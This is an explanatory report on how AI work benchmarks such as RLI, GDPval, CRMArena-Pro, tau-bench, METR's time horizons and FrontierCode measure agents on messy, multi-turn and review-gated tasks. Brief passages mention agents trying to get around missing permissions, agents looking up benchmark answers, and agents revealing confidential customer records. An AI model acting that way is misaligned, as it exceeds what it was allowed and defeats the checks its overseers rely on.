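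The July score first appeared as 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that this run covered only 218 of the 240 projects, and that the score would be 14.6% if the model failed the other 22. The final figure implies that it passed three of them.

The November score comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which also lists 21.3% for Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1. Opus 5.5 and Astra differ by only one project, which is not a meaningful difference. The increase from 43 projects for Fable 5.1 to 99 for Fable 5.2 is far too large to be due to chance.

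Over the whole period, the best rate doubled about every three months. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, cautions against projecting this pace to 2030, because the score cannot exceed 100%. From 41.3%, it can double only once more.

GPQA is saturated, so it showed very little of this improvement. Between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.1, the GPQA score rose from 91.3% to 93.7%, a gain of about five questions, while the number of RLI projects passed more than quadrupled. Anthropic's benchmark table for Fable 5.2 doesn't include GPQA.

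GPQA scores also don't reliably predict how the leading models rank on RLI. GPT-5.5 scored 93.5% on GPQA and Fable 5 scored 92.6%, a gap well within the noise, but Fable 5 passed 38 RLI projects and GPT-5.5 passed 15.

Results on Agents' Last Exam, another broad benchmark for agents, agree more closely with GPQA. In September 2026 OpenAI published scores of 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra, 55.5% for Claude Opus 5, 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 48.7% for Fable 5. The models rank in the same order on GPQA, except that Sol is ahead of Opus 5. Four models are too few to prove much, but small differences on GPQA may carry some information. The gap between the best and worst of the four is 3.4 points on GPQA and 10.6 on Agents' Last Exam, so the models are much easier to tell apart on Agents' Last Exam.

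Progress on GDPval is harder to track. The best model in the original 2025 paper, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons, and by February 2026 the top score had reached 74%. OpenAI did not include GDPval in its launch tables for GPT-6 Astra.

Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, which has no human deliverables to compare with. An AI judge compares the models' outputs with one another, and the results become Elo ratings, in which a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Opus 5 scored 1861 on the second version, more than 100 points above Fable 5.

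Even the newest work benchmarks can differ on how the same two models compare. On AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work, Anthropic lists nearly equal Elo ratings of 1800 for Opus 5.5 and 1785 for Fable 5.2. On RLI, Fable 5.2 passes almost twice as many projects as Opus 5.5. A firm that writes briefing papers and a firm that makes product videos could reasonably choose different models.

### Why GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on RLI

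The gap is too large for any difference in settings to explain, although GPT-5.2 ran at a higher reasoning effort on GDPval than on RLI. Brand and Burnham point out that RLI tasks take humans longer and that AI models are generally weak at multimedia work.

Project length looks like the weaker explanation. The Center for AI Safety grouped the RLI projects by how long they had taken the freelancers and found that the success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. It should have fallen if projects were chains of steps, each with some chance of failure. Models still could not do some jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music, but they finished some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. This comparison covers only RLI projects, so length might still explain part of the difference between the two benchmarks.

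The type of output probably matters more. Most GDPval tasks end in a document, spreadsheet or set of slides, which a model can produce by writing text and code. For the ring, the model has to shape an object, inspect it from several sides and detect errors in the prongs. In Scale Labs' analysis of early RLI failures, 46% of failed projects were of poor quality, often amateurish or childlike, and 36% were incomplete, for example because a video stopped too soon. A project could have more than one fault. The early successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval.

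Many designers work in Photoshop or Fusion 360, a program for designing physical parts. Neither runs on the Linux desktop that RLI gave the models, so the models had to use free substitutes that can do less.

The two benchmarks also combine evaluators' verdicts differently. GDPval averages them, while RLI takes the majority of three. Suppose each evaluator independently has a 20% chance of approving a borderline video. Averaging gives the model an expected score of 20%, but the chance that at least two of three evaluators approve is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or about 10%. Voting therefore lowers the scores of models that usually fail and raises those of models that usually succeed. This effect is far too small to explain the gap between 71% and 2.5%.

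### Set-ups that hide ability and judges that exaggerate it

A low score may reflect the scaffold as much as the model. In the first RLI evaluations, models had one hour per project and little relevant software installed. The command-line scaffold also steered them towards particular tools, such as a video generator that often garbled text.

By July 2026 the Center for AI Safety was allowing up to 24 hours per project, on a machine with more than 30 professional applications. It had also added a second agent that criticised each deliverable as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The published trend therefore compares new models with old models that had worse set-ups, so some of the rise from 4.2% to 15.8% must come from the improved set-up.

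Changes to the test set-up probably don't explain most of the rise in scores. Opus 4.5 already had more time and better software than the first models, yet it passed only 3.75% of projects. The three models tested in July shared the new set-up, but their scores ranged from 6.3% to 15.8%. Fable 5 did have a larger budget, because it costs more to run.

GDPval scores also depend on simple instructions in the prompt. Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its work and to look at its files as images before submitting them. The share of runs in which it did so rose from 15% to 97%, black squares disappeared from its PDFs, and its win rate rose by five points. APEX-Agents may also understate what models can do. Its scaffold offers 79 tools, many of which repackage software that models can already use, and Brand and Burnham suspect, but haven't tested, that an ordinary coding agent would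 do better.

AI judges can inflate scores. The Center for AI Safety built one for RLI and adjusted it until its pass rate on four older systems matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. It then passed far too many of the newer models' projects, accepting 17.9% of GPT-5.5's where humans accepted 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's where humans accepted 8.33%. It still ranked the models much as the humans did.

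One architecture project shows how this can happen. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was untextured and misshapen. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it, a kind of task AI agents are still bad at. An AI judge is therefore safer for ranking models than for estimating how much work they can do. RLI's judge failed on complicated media files, so the problem may be milder on APEX-Agents, where the judge mostly checks facts in text.

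### What the tasks leave out

All three benchmarks give the model one set of instructions and grade its response. In real work, a freelancer designing a ring would send the client a sketch and ask about the prongs, and an employee might learn halfway through that the boss wanted something else. Brand and Burnham regard the lack of such exchanges as a major limit on realism. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for GDPval, and models scored lower in their experiment that provided less context.

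GDPval and RLI also supply the files the task needs and little else. This suits freelance work better than a job inside a company, since a freelancer usually gets just a brief and a folder. APEX-Agents adds duplicates and half-finished projects, but nobody has shown that this artificial clutter resembles the clutter in a real firm.

None of the tasks is set in a business with its own policies, strategy and history. The account manager's quote might be correct but still a mistake if, for example, the firm promised this client a discount last year or wants to stop selling that product. GDPval excludes tasks that depend on extensive unwritten knowledge, proprietary software, personal information or communication between people. All three benchmarks remove private details from their data, which is necessary for publication but tends to simplify the data.

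Brand and Burnham also worry about the incentives of the people who supplied the tasks. RLI's developers paid freelancers an average of $41 for an old work sample, which gave the freelancers little reason to reconstruct the client's brief carefully. The deliverable is less of a concern, since the freelancer made it for a paying customer. In GDPval, experts made the human deliverables for the benchmark. OpenAI says it paid them well but doesn't say how much, or whether better work earned more. If some experts put in less effort than they would for an employer, the models were compared with weaker human work.

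Web access causes a smaller problem for GDPval. More than half of its tasks involve research, and about 5% are set at a date that has now passed. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model can now look up what happened.

Outsiders can inspect all of APEX-Agents but only ten RLI projects. Keeping the other 230 private makes it harder for developers to train on them, but also makes the benchmark harder to check. Epoch AI, which reviews benchmarks, gives RLI the verdict "Not enough info" on its *Remote Labor Index* page.

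### Coverage of the labour market

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) and GDPval both cover less than their names suggest. RLI covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, and GDPval covers 44 occupations, with no manual work. Agent benchmarks as a whole are more lopsided. In March 2026 Wang and colleagues mapped 43 of them, with 72,342 tasks, to US occupations and found that they concentrate heavily on programming relative to its share of employment and wages. Programming tests are cheap to build because code is easy to run and check automatically. The benchmarks cover management and legal work much less, although mistakes there can be just as expensive.

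Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think benchmarks shouldn't aim for broad coverage. They criticise GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing fields by share of GDP or from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. In their view, AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields, and many ordinary tasks aren't worth the price of the best models. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, finance, law and biology, and they deliberately left out government and real estate.

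This approach is a sensible way to find out which new model is worth a higher price, but it would give a poor estimate of how much of the economy's work AI can do, because the designers picked the fields where they expected AI to matter most. A better estimate would need sampling closer to GDPval's, with many more tasks per occupation.

### What a saturated work benchmark would show

If models reached the ceiling on RLI, they could take a complete brief for a design or video job and usually return something a reasonable client would accept. That would matter a great deal commercially to freelancers and their customers. If models reached the ceiling on GDPval, experts would rarely prefer a professional's document to the model's when both started from the same instructions. Brand and Burnham expect such results to change office jobs as coding agents have changed programming, with people spending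 less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it.

The effect on a whole job could still be modest. Suppose self-contained tasks take up half of an analyst's week, and briefing the model and checking its output takes 30% as long as doing those tasks by hand. The week's work would then take 65% of the original time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3). Work benchmarks measure neither share. Even in the occupations that OpenAI classed as digital, up to 40% of the weighted tasks may not be digital.

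To test something closer to a whole job, Epoch AI gave models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use the organisation's tools, and staff judged the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the marks on average. In a later test by Hong, Fable 5.2, which passes 41.3% of RLI projects, was among the models that fell short of Epoch's standard for employees.

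## Messy data, multi-step conversations and awkward tools

Mess may be one reason why Claude Fable 5.2 fell short on Epoch AI's own tasks, but those tasks also differ from the Remote Labor Index's in subject and in how strictly people judged the results. To measure the effect of mess, researchers have to add it to a task and keep everything else the same.

### Kinds of mess

"Messy" covers several different problems, and a model that copes with one may fail at another.

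| Kind of mess | Example | How a capable model can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or contradictory records | Two systems give different addresses for a customer | It picks one without mentioning the conflict |
| Irrelevant files | A folder holds four drafts of a contract | It works carefully from the wrong draft |
| Unstated requirements | Everyone at the firm knows that quotes exclude tax | It does what the request says and the quote is unusable |
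| Changing instructions | The client halves the budget after the first draft | It keeps some of the old assumptions |
| Missing permissions | The agent cannot open the finance system | It stops, or tries to get around the restriction |
| Old software | A stock system accepts entries only through its own screens | It knows the right entry but cannot make it |

Missing permissions and old software are forms of tool friction, the effort and failures caused by the software a task requires. Researchers have studied tool friction much less than messy data or multi-step conversations, partly because it is hard to reproduce outside the company that uses the software.

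Spotting a problem in the data is not enough, since an agent may carry on regardless, as the biology agents described earlier often did.

### Leaving things unsaid

Patwardhan and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that tested the same jobs with less detailed instructions. They cut GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find particular data in the attached files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. In expert grading, GPT-5 did worse on the shortened prompts than on the full ones, and it struggled in particular to work out the missing context.

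Some of the deleted details, such as a preferred format, may have been impossible to infer from the files, and GPT-5 had nobody to ask for them, as a new employee would have done. Patwardhan and colleagues don't describe any human attempts at the shortened tasks, so it isn't clear how much of the drop a person would have avoided.

GDPval's full prompts may also be less artificial than they look. The expert graders rated 89% of the tasks as well specified, meaning the instructions were about as clear and detailed as they would expect at work, and only 8% as underspecified. But experienced people can easily overlook how much they take for granted.

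A small test on real work shows how much this background knowledge helps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the METR paper that introduced time horizons, describes a test of three models on some open issues from METR's own code. One issue required simple comments in ten files. Someone who maintains the code finished it in five minutes. An outside contractor took 93 minutes, and the models failed in all of their attempts, about 30 in total.

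The contractors had trouble because they often didn't know the tools, and they sometimes asked what a particular statistical method was. The models knew the tools and methods but struggled with the larger context of a real codebase. GPQA tests the sort of knowledge the models already had. The five-minute job is a good example of a task that is easy only for insiders, though the sample was only a handful of issues and the models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1) are now old.

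### Clutter that slows people but not models

Kwa and colleagues also made a search task harder. The task involves finding a fact in a collection of research papers, and they replaced the folder names with random numbers and the file names with meaningless ones like "final", and no longer told the solver which report to look in. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of the model o1 rose from 34% to 50%.

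The original, tidy prompt mentioned the "AR report", but the name in the document was "ARA report". Given that prompt, o1 often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. When the prompt left out the misleading name, o1 searched more widely and found the report more often.

The experiment changed the prompt as well as the file names, so it doesn't isolate the effect of clutter. It also included only about a hundred runs. If half of them used each version, the 16-point difference is about 1.6 standard errors and could be chance. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that whatever annoys an office worker will also hinder a model, since a program can open every file in a folder in seconds. The cluttered file systems in APEX-Agents don't show whether clutter hinders models, because Mercor also made those tasks hard in other ways.

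### From tidy databases to company databases

Company databases are often messy. Many tests of AI on databases use text-to-SQL tasks, in which the model turns a plain-language question into SQL, the standard database query language. The original 2018 Spider benchmark has fairly small and tidy databases. Its 2024 successor, Spider 2.0, has 632 tasks based on company use, and many of its databases have more than 1,000 columns. An agent built on OpenAI's o1-preview solved 21.3% of the Spider 2.0 tasks, compared with a score of 91.2% on the original Spider.

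Suppose a manager wants last quarter's revenue. A tidy database has one sales table with an amount column, but a company may have separate columns for orders, invoices and payments, refunds in another table, and a financial year that starts in April. A model can write a valid query that uses the wrong column. The database then returns a believable number and no error message, so nothing prompts the model to check its query.

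The drop from 91.2% to 21.3% overstates the effect of messy data, because Spider 2.0 also has more complicated questions, some of which need queries of over 100 lines. The scores date from 2024 and don't reflect what current models can do, but they show that AI can score above 90% on a tidy version of a job and still fail most of a company-style version.

### Getting information out of a customer

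Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025), in *CRMArena-Pro*, compared tasks given in one message with tasks that take a conversation. They work at Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers and sales, and they filled two Salesforce systems with artificial records, one for a simulated company that sells to businesses (29,101 records) and one for a simulated company that sells to consumers (54,569). The benchmark has 19 kinds of task, such as sending a support case to the right queue or checking whether a sales quote contains an invalid combination of products.

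In the single-turn version, the agent receives the whole request at once. In the multi-turn version, a language model plays a user with a randomly chosen personality, who starts with incomplete information and reveals the rest bit by bit. The agent has to ask follow-up questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model overall, had these success rates:

| Skill | Business sales, single-turn | Business sales, multi-turn | Consumer sales, single-turn | Consumer sales, multi-turn |
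|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a workflow | 83.0% | 54.5% | 90.0% | 40.0% |
| Checking against policy | 41.0% | 27.0% | 42.0% | 25.8% |
| Finding answers in text | 34.7% | 20.7% | 36.2% | 19.8% |
| Querying the database | 57.6% | 38.3% | 64.9% | 35.9% |
| Average | 54.1% | 35.1% | 58.3% | 30.0% |

From single-turn to multi-turn tasks, Gemini's success rate fell by about a third at the business-sales company and by nearly half at the consumer-sales company. The paper's summary gives a fall from 58% to 35%, but that compares one company's single-turn score with the other's multi-turn score.

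Scores fell most on workflow tasks, although these were the easiest when the agent had the whole request. Clear rules are easy to follow when all the inputs are known, but one missing input can lead the agent to the wrong step. Huang and colleagues examined 20 of Gemini's failed conversations. The agent had not obtained everything it needed in nine of them, and the simulated user was at fault in only one. Better models also tended to ask more questions.

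The multi-turn conversations lowered scores much more than they changed the models' ranking. For business sales, the rank correlation between the nine models' single-turn and multi-turn averages is 0.98, and only the bottom two swap places. For consumer sales it is about 0.7, mainly because Meta's Llama 4 Maverick drops from fourth place to last. A tidy test may therefore rank models fairly well but predict poorly how much work they can do, at least when the models differ as widely as these did.

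CRMArena-Pro is still cleaner than a real company's systems in some ways. Huang and colleagues removed duplicates and checked the format and plausibility of the artificial records, so the agents met few of the contradictions common in real customer databases. The agents also queried the data in two query languages, while the human experts who reviewed the systems used the ordinary screens. About two-thirds of those experts rated the business data as realistic or very realistic, and 62% rated the consumer data that way. The benchmark's users reveal their requests gradually, which is easier to handle than a client who changes their mind.

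### Rules that nobody mentioned

The same benchmark includes requests that an agent should refuse, such as a customer's request for someone else's phone number or order details. Others are for internal sales figures or unpublished pricing rules. With the standard instructions, which did not mention confidentiality, no model refused more than 3% of these requests in the business system.

Huang and colleagues then added explicit guidelines to the instructions. In single-turn tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate rose from 0.4% to 24.2%, while its success on two legitimate customer-facing tasks fell from 38.8% to 33.1%. GPT-4o mini's refusal rate rose the most, to 62.9%, and its success on the legitimate tasks did not fall, though it was only 8.5%. The guidelines usually worked less well in conversations, where GPT-4o mini's refusal rate, for example, was 47.9%. They suggest that the instructions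 become less prominent as the agent focuses on the conversation.

A sensible company wouldn't rely on instructions alone to stop an agent from revealing one customer's records to another. If the software prevents the agent from reading those records, the agent can't reveal them, whatever the prompt says. But such restrictions may also prevent it from finishing legitimate work. Privacy rules can also keep data away from a model altogether.

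### Following policy every time

The τ-bench family tests whether agents follow a company's written rules while they talk to a customer. In the first version, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024, the agent works for a shop or an airline, and a language model plays the customer. The agent has a policy document and tools for looking up and changing orders or bookings. If the policy forbids changes to a cheap ticket, the agent has to refuse, even if the customer has a sympathetic story. The benchmark mainly checks whether the database ends up in the right state.

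A company needs an agent that gets this right every time, not just on average. Yao and colleagues therefore used a measure called pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at the same task succeed. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. If every attempt has a 90% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

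Coding tests often use a similar-looking measure, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the same agent, it is almost 100% with eight attempts. That figure is useful when a company can easily identify a successful attempt and discard the others, but an agent issuing a customer's refund gets only one attempt.

In the original tests, GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks overall, and its pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25%.

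Agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass^k scores, because pass^k also depends on how failures are spread across tasks. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task has a pass^8 of 43%. One that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is 90%. The second agent is far more useful, since the company can learn which tasks not to give it.

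Real models fall in between. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of software tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours. It always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on that last third, its overall success rate would be 50%. Treating attempts as independent would give a pass^8 of 0.4%, but the true figure would be about 33%.

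The second version, τ²-bench, added phone support, in which the customer has to change settings on their own phone. Agents scored significantly lower when they had to guide the customer than when they could operate everything themselves. In 2025, GPT-4.1 completed about 34% of the phone-support tasks. By the end of that year, OpenAI reported 98.7% for GPT-5.2, so conversation with a simulated customer was no longer a serious obstacle in that setting.

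The newer τ³-Banking, one of the work benchmarks in Zhu's data, adds a large, untidy body of policy. The agent handles bank customers' accounts and must find the applicable rules among roughly 700 linked documents. In the first results, from early 2026, the best models completed only about a quarter of the tasks. They had trouble finding the right documents, and also applying complicated rules once they had found them.

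Searching for rules is difficult partly because errors compound. If a request depends on three documents and the agent independently finds each one 80% of the time, it finds all three only 51% of the time. A missing document may also be hard to detect, since the other two can look like a complete answer.

### METR's messiness scores

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure mess directly. Two contractors and a researcher recorded which of 16 features each of METR's longer tasks had. The features included the possibility of an irreversible mistake, an environment that changes by itself, scoring that is partly unexplained, and the lack of a way to check an answer before submitting it. A task's messiness score is the number of features it has.

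The average was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that "write a good research paper" would score between 9 and 15.

Messier tasks also tend to take longer, and longer tasks have lower success rates. The researchers therefore predicted each task's success rate from its length and compared the prediction with the actual rate. After accounting for length, each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate on METR's main set of software tasks by about 8 percentage points, and messiness explained a quarter of the remaining variation.

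If models succeed 70% of the time on a task of average messiness, this estimate implies a success rate of about 30% on a task five points messier. At nine points above average, the rate would be below zero, so the linear estimate can't be extended to tasks as messy as a research paper. The effect may also be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers chose features they expected to cause trouble for the models of the time.

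Progress was no slower on the messier tasks. Among tasks that take a person less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and cleaner halves. Models were worse at the messier tasks throughout, but their progress on those tasks showed no sign of a plateau.

METR describes its time-horizon tasks as much "cleaner" than real paid work. It also reports that AI systems perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when scoring is automatic. In METR's view, an eight-hour time horizon is closer to what a new hire or outside contractor can do in eight hours than to what an experienced employee can.

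In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. When METR had models design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

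The failure to produce even one useful design is striking, though METR's staff design such tests for a living and probably set a high bar. The results also reflect judgment more than the ability to handle messy data. A model could be excellent at reconciling contradictory invoices and still be unable to identify which experiments are worth running.

### Is mess a passing obstacle?

Optimists reply that agents can now deal with messy data and awkward tools themselves. An agent can compare two customer lists, merge the duplicates and flag the remaining conflicts. If an old stock system has no modern interface, the agent can write a connector, a small program that moves data between it and newer software. Much of this work is programming that can be tested quickly, by checking whether the connector runs and the totals match. Developers have made their fastest progress on tasks that a computer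 can check, since they can train models by rewarding successful attempts.

The rise in phone-support scores from 34% to 98.7% supports this view, as does the parallel progress on METR's cleaner and messier tasks. Older models also had crude faults that newer ones soon lost. Kwa and colleagues found that over a third of the failures they examined for a 2023 version of GPT-4 came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with two out of 32 for o1.

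If messiness shortens a model's time horizon by a constant factor, rapid progress will make up for it fairly soon. Kwa and colleagues calculate that halving a model's time horizon sets it back by 0.6 years when horizons double every 218 days. Newsroom America gives a more recent doubling time of four months. At that pace, a tenfold reduction would take about 13 months (3.3 doublings) to make up. But METR's tasks cover only the lower half of its messiness scale, and nobody has shown that the factor stays constant in the upper half.

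Evidence from inside a company is more mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how AI agents are speeding up the company's research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. The result is impressive for work in a real organisation, but an average would badly mislead anyone deciding which tasks to delegate.

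OpenAI is also an unusually favourable place to use agents, because its staff build them and can presumably change the software, documentation and permissions to suit them. A hospital with a 20-year-old records system has much less freedom to make such changes, even if it uses the same model.

Better models won't solve every problem with messy data and awkward tools. When two departments record different prices for the same product, an agent can find the conflict, but someone has to decide which price is right. Some rules are known to employees but not written down. A connector needs permission to run, and the person who can grant it may have good reasons to refuse. In such cases the agent mainly needs to recognise what information or permission it lacks and ask the right person, which Gemini often failed to do in CRMArena-Pro. That benchmark's scores come from models from early 2025 or earlier,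 and today's models are probably much better at asking.

Even when an agent can clean up the mess, the work costs money. According to Udinmwen, some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. Suppose a connector to an old system costs $5,000 to build, test and get approved. That adds 50 cents to the cost of each order if a company uses it for 10,000 orders, but $250 if it has only 20, and doing those 20 by hand may well be cheaper.

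## Acceptance, checking costs and the value of a finished task

An agent's work is worth nothing to a company until someone there decides to use it. This decision is unusually easy to study in open-source software, where maintainers read each proposed change and either merge it into the official code or send it back. In March 2026 METR published a study of how often maintainers would merge AI-written changes that had already passed a benchmark's tests.

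### From passing tests to passing review

The benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. A model submits a code change, and automated tests check whether it resolves the issue. METR recruited four maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 changes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to check whether the tests reject good work. It found that they had done so for only one of 27 issues.

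Maintainers don't judge every change consistently, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%.

After this correction, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 35 points without it. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests about 58% of the time, while maintainers would have merged about 23% of their changes, or a third after the correction. METR summarizes this as maintainers turning down roughly half of the changes that pass.

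The correction is reasonable but has two problems, though neither comes close to eliminating the gap. First, it relies on only 47 human changes, so the 68% has a 95% interval of roughly 55% to 81%, and the average gap could be anywhere from 16 to 30 points. Second, it assumes that maintainers never accept a bad change. If they accept one bad change in ten, a raw rate of 34% means that about 41% of the changes were good, not 50%.

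Some of the rejected changes passed the tests but didn't fix the issue. Others broke code elsewhere in the project, were too long, or ignored the project's conventions. These faults take very different amounts of time to correct, since a maintainer can tidy up clumsy code in minutes but may have to start again if the fix doesn't work. Newer models had a better mix of faults. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the progress was mostly in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models in that area.

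METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. The most recent model dates from late 2025, and most of the changes were small (the human versions averaged about 17 lines). One condition favoured the models, since METR told the maintainers to ignore the usual requirement that a change include its own tests.

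It is also unclear whether the gap is growing. Across all five models, test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance, with a standard error of 5.5. For the models that were the best at release, the difference falls to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend.

Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor. The best pass rate on it had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests reject working code because it doesn't match details missing from the instructions. Others are so weak that they accept an incomplete fix. For 9.4% of the tasks, this was the engineers' most common complaint. OpenAI has withdrawn its earlier recommendation of the benchmark.

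### FrontierCode

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around the maintainer's decision whether to merge a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 developers who maintain these projects wrote the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. They also decided which faults would make them refuse a change. A solution with any of these faults, called "blockers", scores zero. Any other solution gets a weighted score on the remaining criteria, such as whether the code is readable.

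The grading combines several checks. Ordinary tests show whether the code works. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes both before and after the fix does not detect the fault. The grader limits which files a change may touch, and a language model reviews the style.

One task shows a fault that ordinary tests miss. The agent has to write a function for printing warnings and use it everywhere in the program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the error stream. The user sees the same text either way. But if a developer later changes the function to send warnings to a file, the first line will go to the file and the others will stay on the screen. The maintainer had made this fault a blocker, so the solution scored zero.

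A maintainer could repair that fault in a minute or two, so a score of zero can understate how useful the code is. The overall score is also lower than the share of solutions a maintainer would merge, because solutions that clear the blockers rarely earn every remaining mark. If those solutions earned 85% of the marks on average, an overall score of 45% would mean that about 53% of solutions were mergeable.

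When the benchmark came out in June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best results, with 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Version 1.1 added a rule against looking up solutions. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a run scores zero if the agent consulted a source that contained the answer. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) then introduced larger tasks in October, with 43% more blockers:

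| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The new version separates the models far better. Opus 5.5 leads Kimi K3 by 28 points on it, compared with about 10 on the old version. Many of the new criteria check thoroughness, meaning whether the agent meets requirements it should infer from the code. For example, if the instructions mention a bug in one place and a neighbouring function has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

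FrontierCode may set a higher standard than real projects do. In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because Cognition found flaws in the original. Human contributors would presumably fail some blockers too, but Cognition, unlike METR, does not correct the scores for this.

Results on private company code are similar. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports that the best system, Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts at tasks such as correcting billing or calculating taxes. The benchmark had only ten tasks, so one unusually easy or hard task could move the score by several points.

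### Part marks and finished work

Work that earns most of the marks can still be unusable. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra earned 65% of the marks on Epoch AI's own tasks, but Hong and colleagues say that staff would have rejected or revised every output if a colleague had submitted it. The models may also have earned the easier marks. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run.

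Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch AI removed that task from the test and now partly automates the work. Because tasks leave the test once a model can do them, the published average slightly understates how well models do the organisation's work as a whole. The chart task also suggests that economic value may arrive in steps. Raising a model's score on a task from 40% to 65% may save no time, while a further rise that makes the output reliably acceptable could save nearly all the time the task takes.

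### Counting the hours

A simple formula shows how acceptance and checking determine whether a model saves time. Suppose an expert lets a model attempt a task, checks the result and, if it isn't good enough, does the whole task by hand. Then

expected hours = c + (1 − a) × H

Let H be the time the task takes a person, c the time it takes to check the model's output, and a the acceptance rate. The expert always spends c checking the output and, if it fails, spends another H doing the task. The expected time saved is a × H − c, so the model saves time only if a is greater than c/H.

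The average GDPval task takes a professional about seven hours. If we assume that checking takes one hour and the expert accepts half of the outputs, the expected time per task is 1 + 0.5 × 7 = 4.5 hours, a saving of 2.5 hours. The break-even acceptance rate is 1/7, or about 14%, so even a fairly unreliable model would be worth trying.

If checking takes three hours, the break-even rate rises to 43%, and a 50% acceptance rate saves only half an hour. The break-even rate can be just as high for short tasks. If an email takes ten minutes to write and five to check, the model has to get it right more than half the time to save time.

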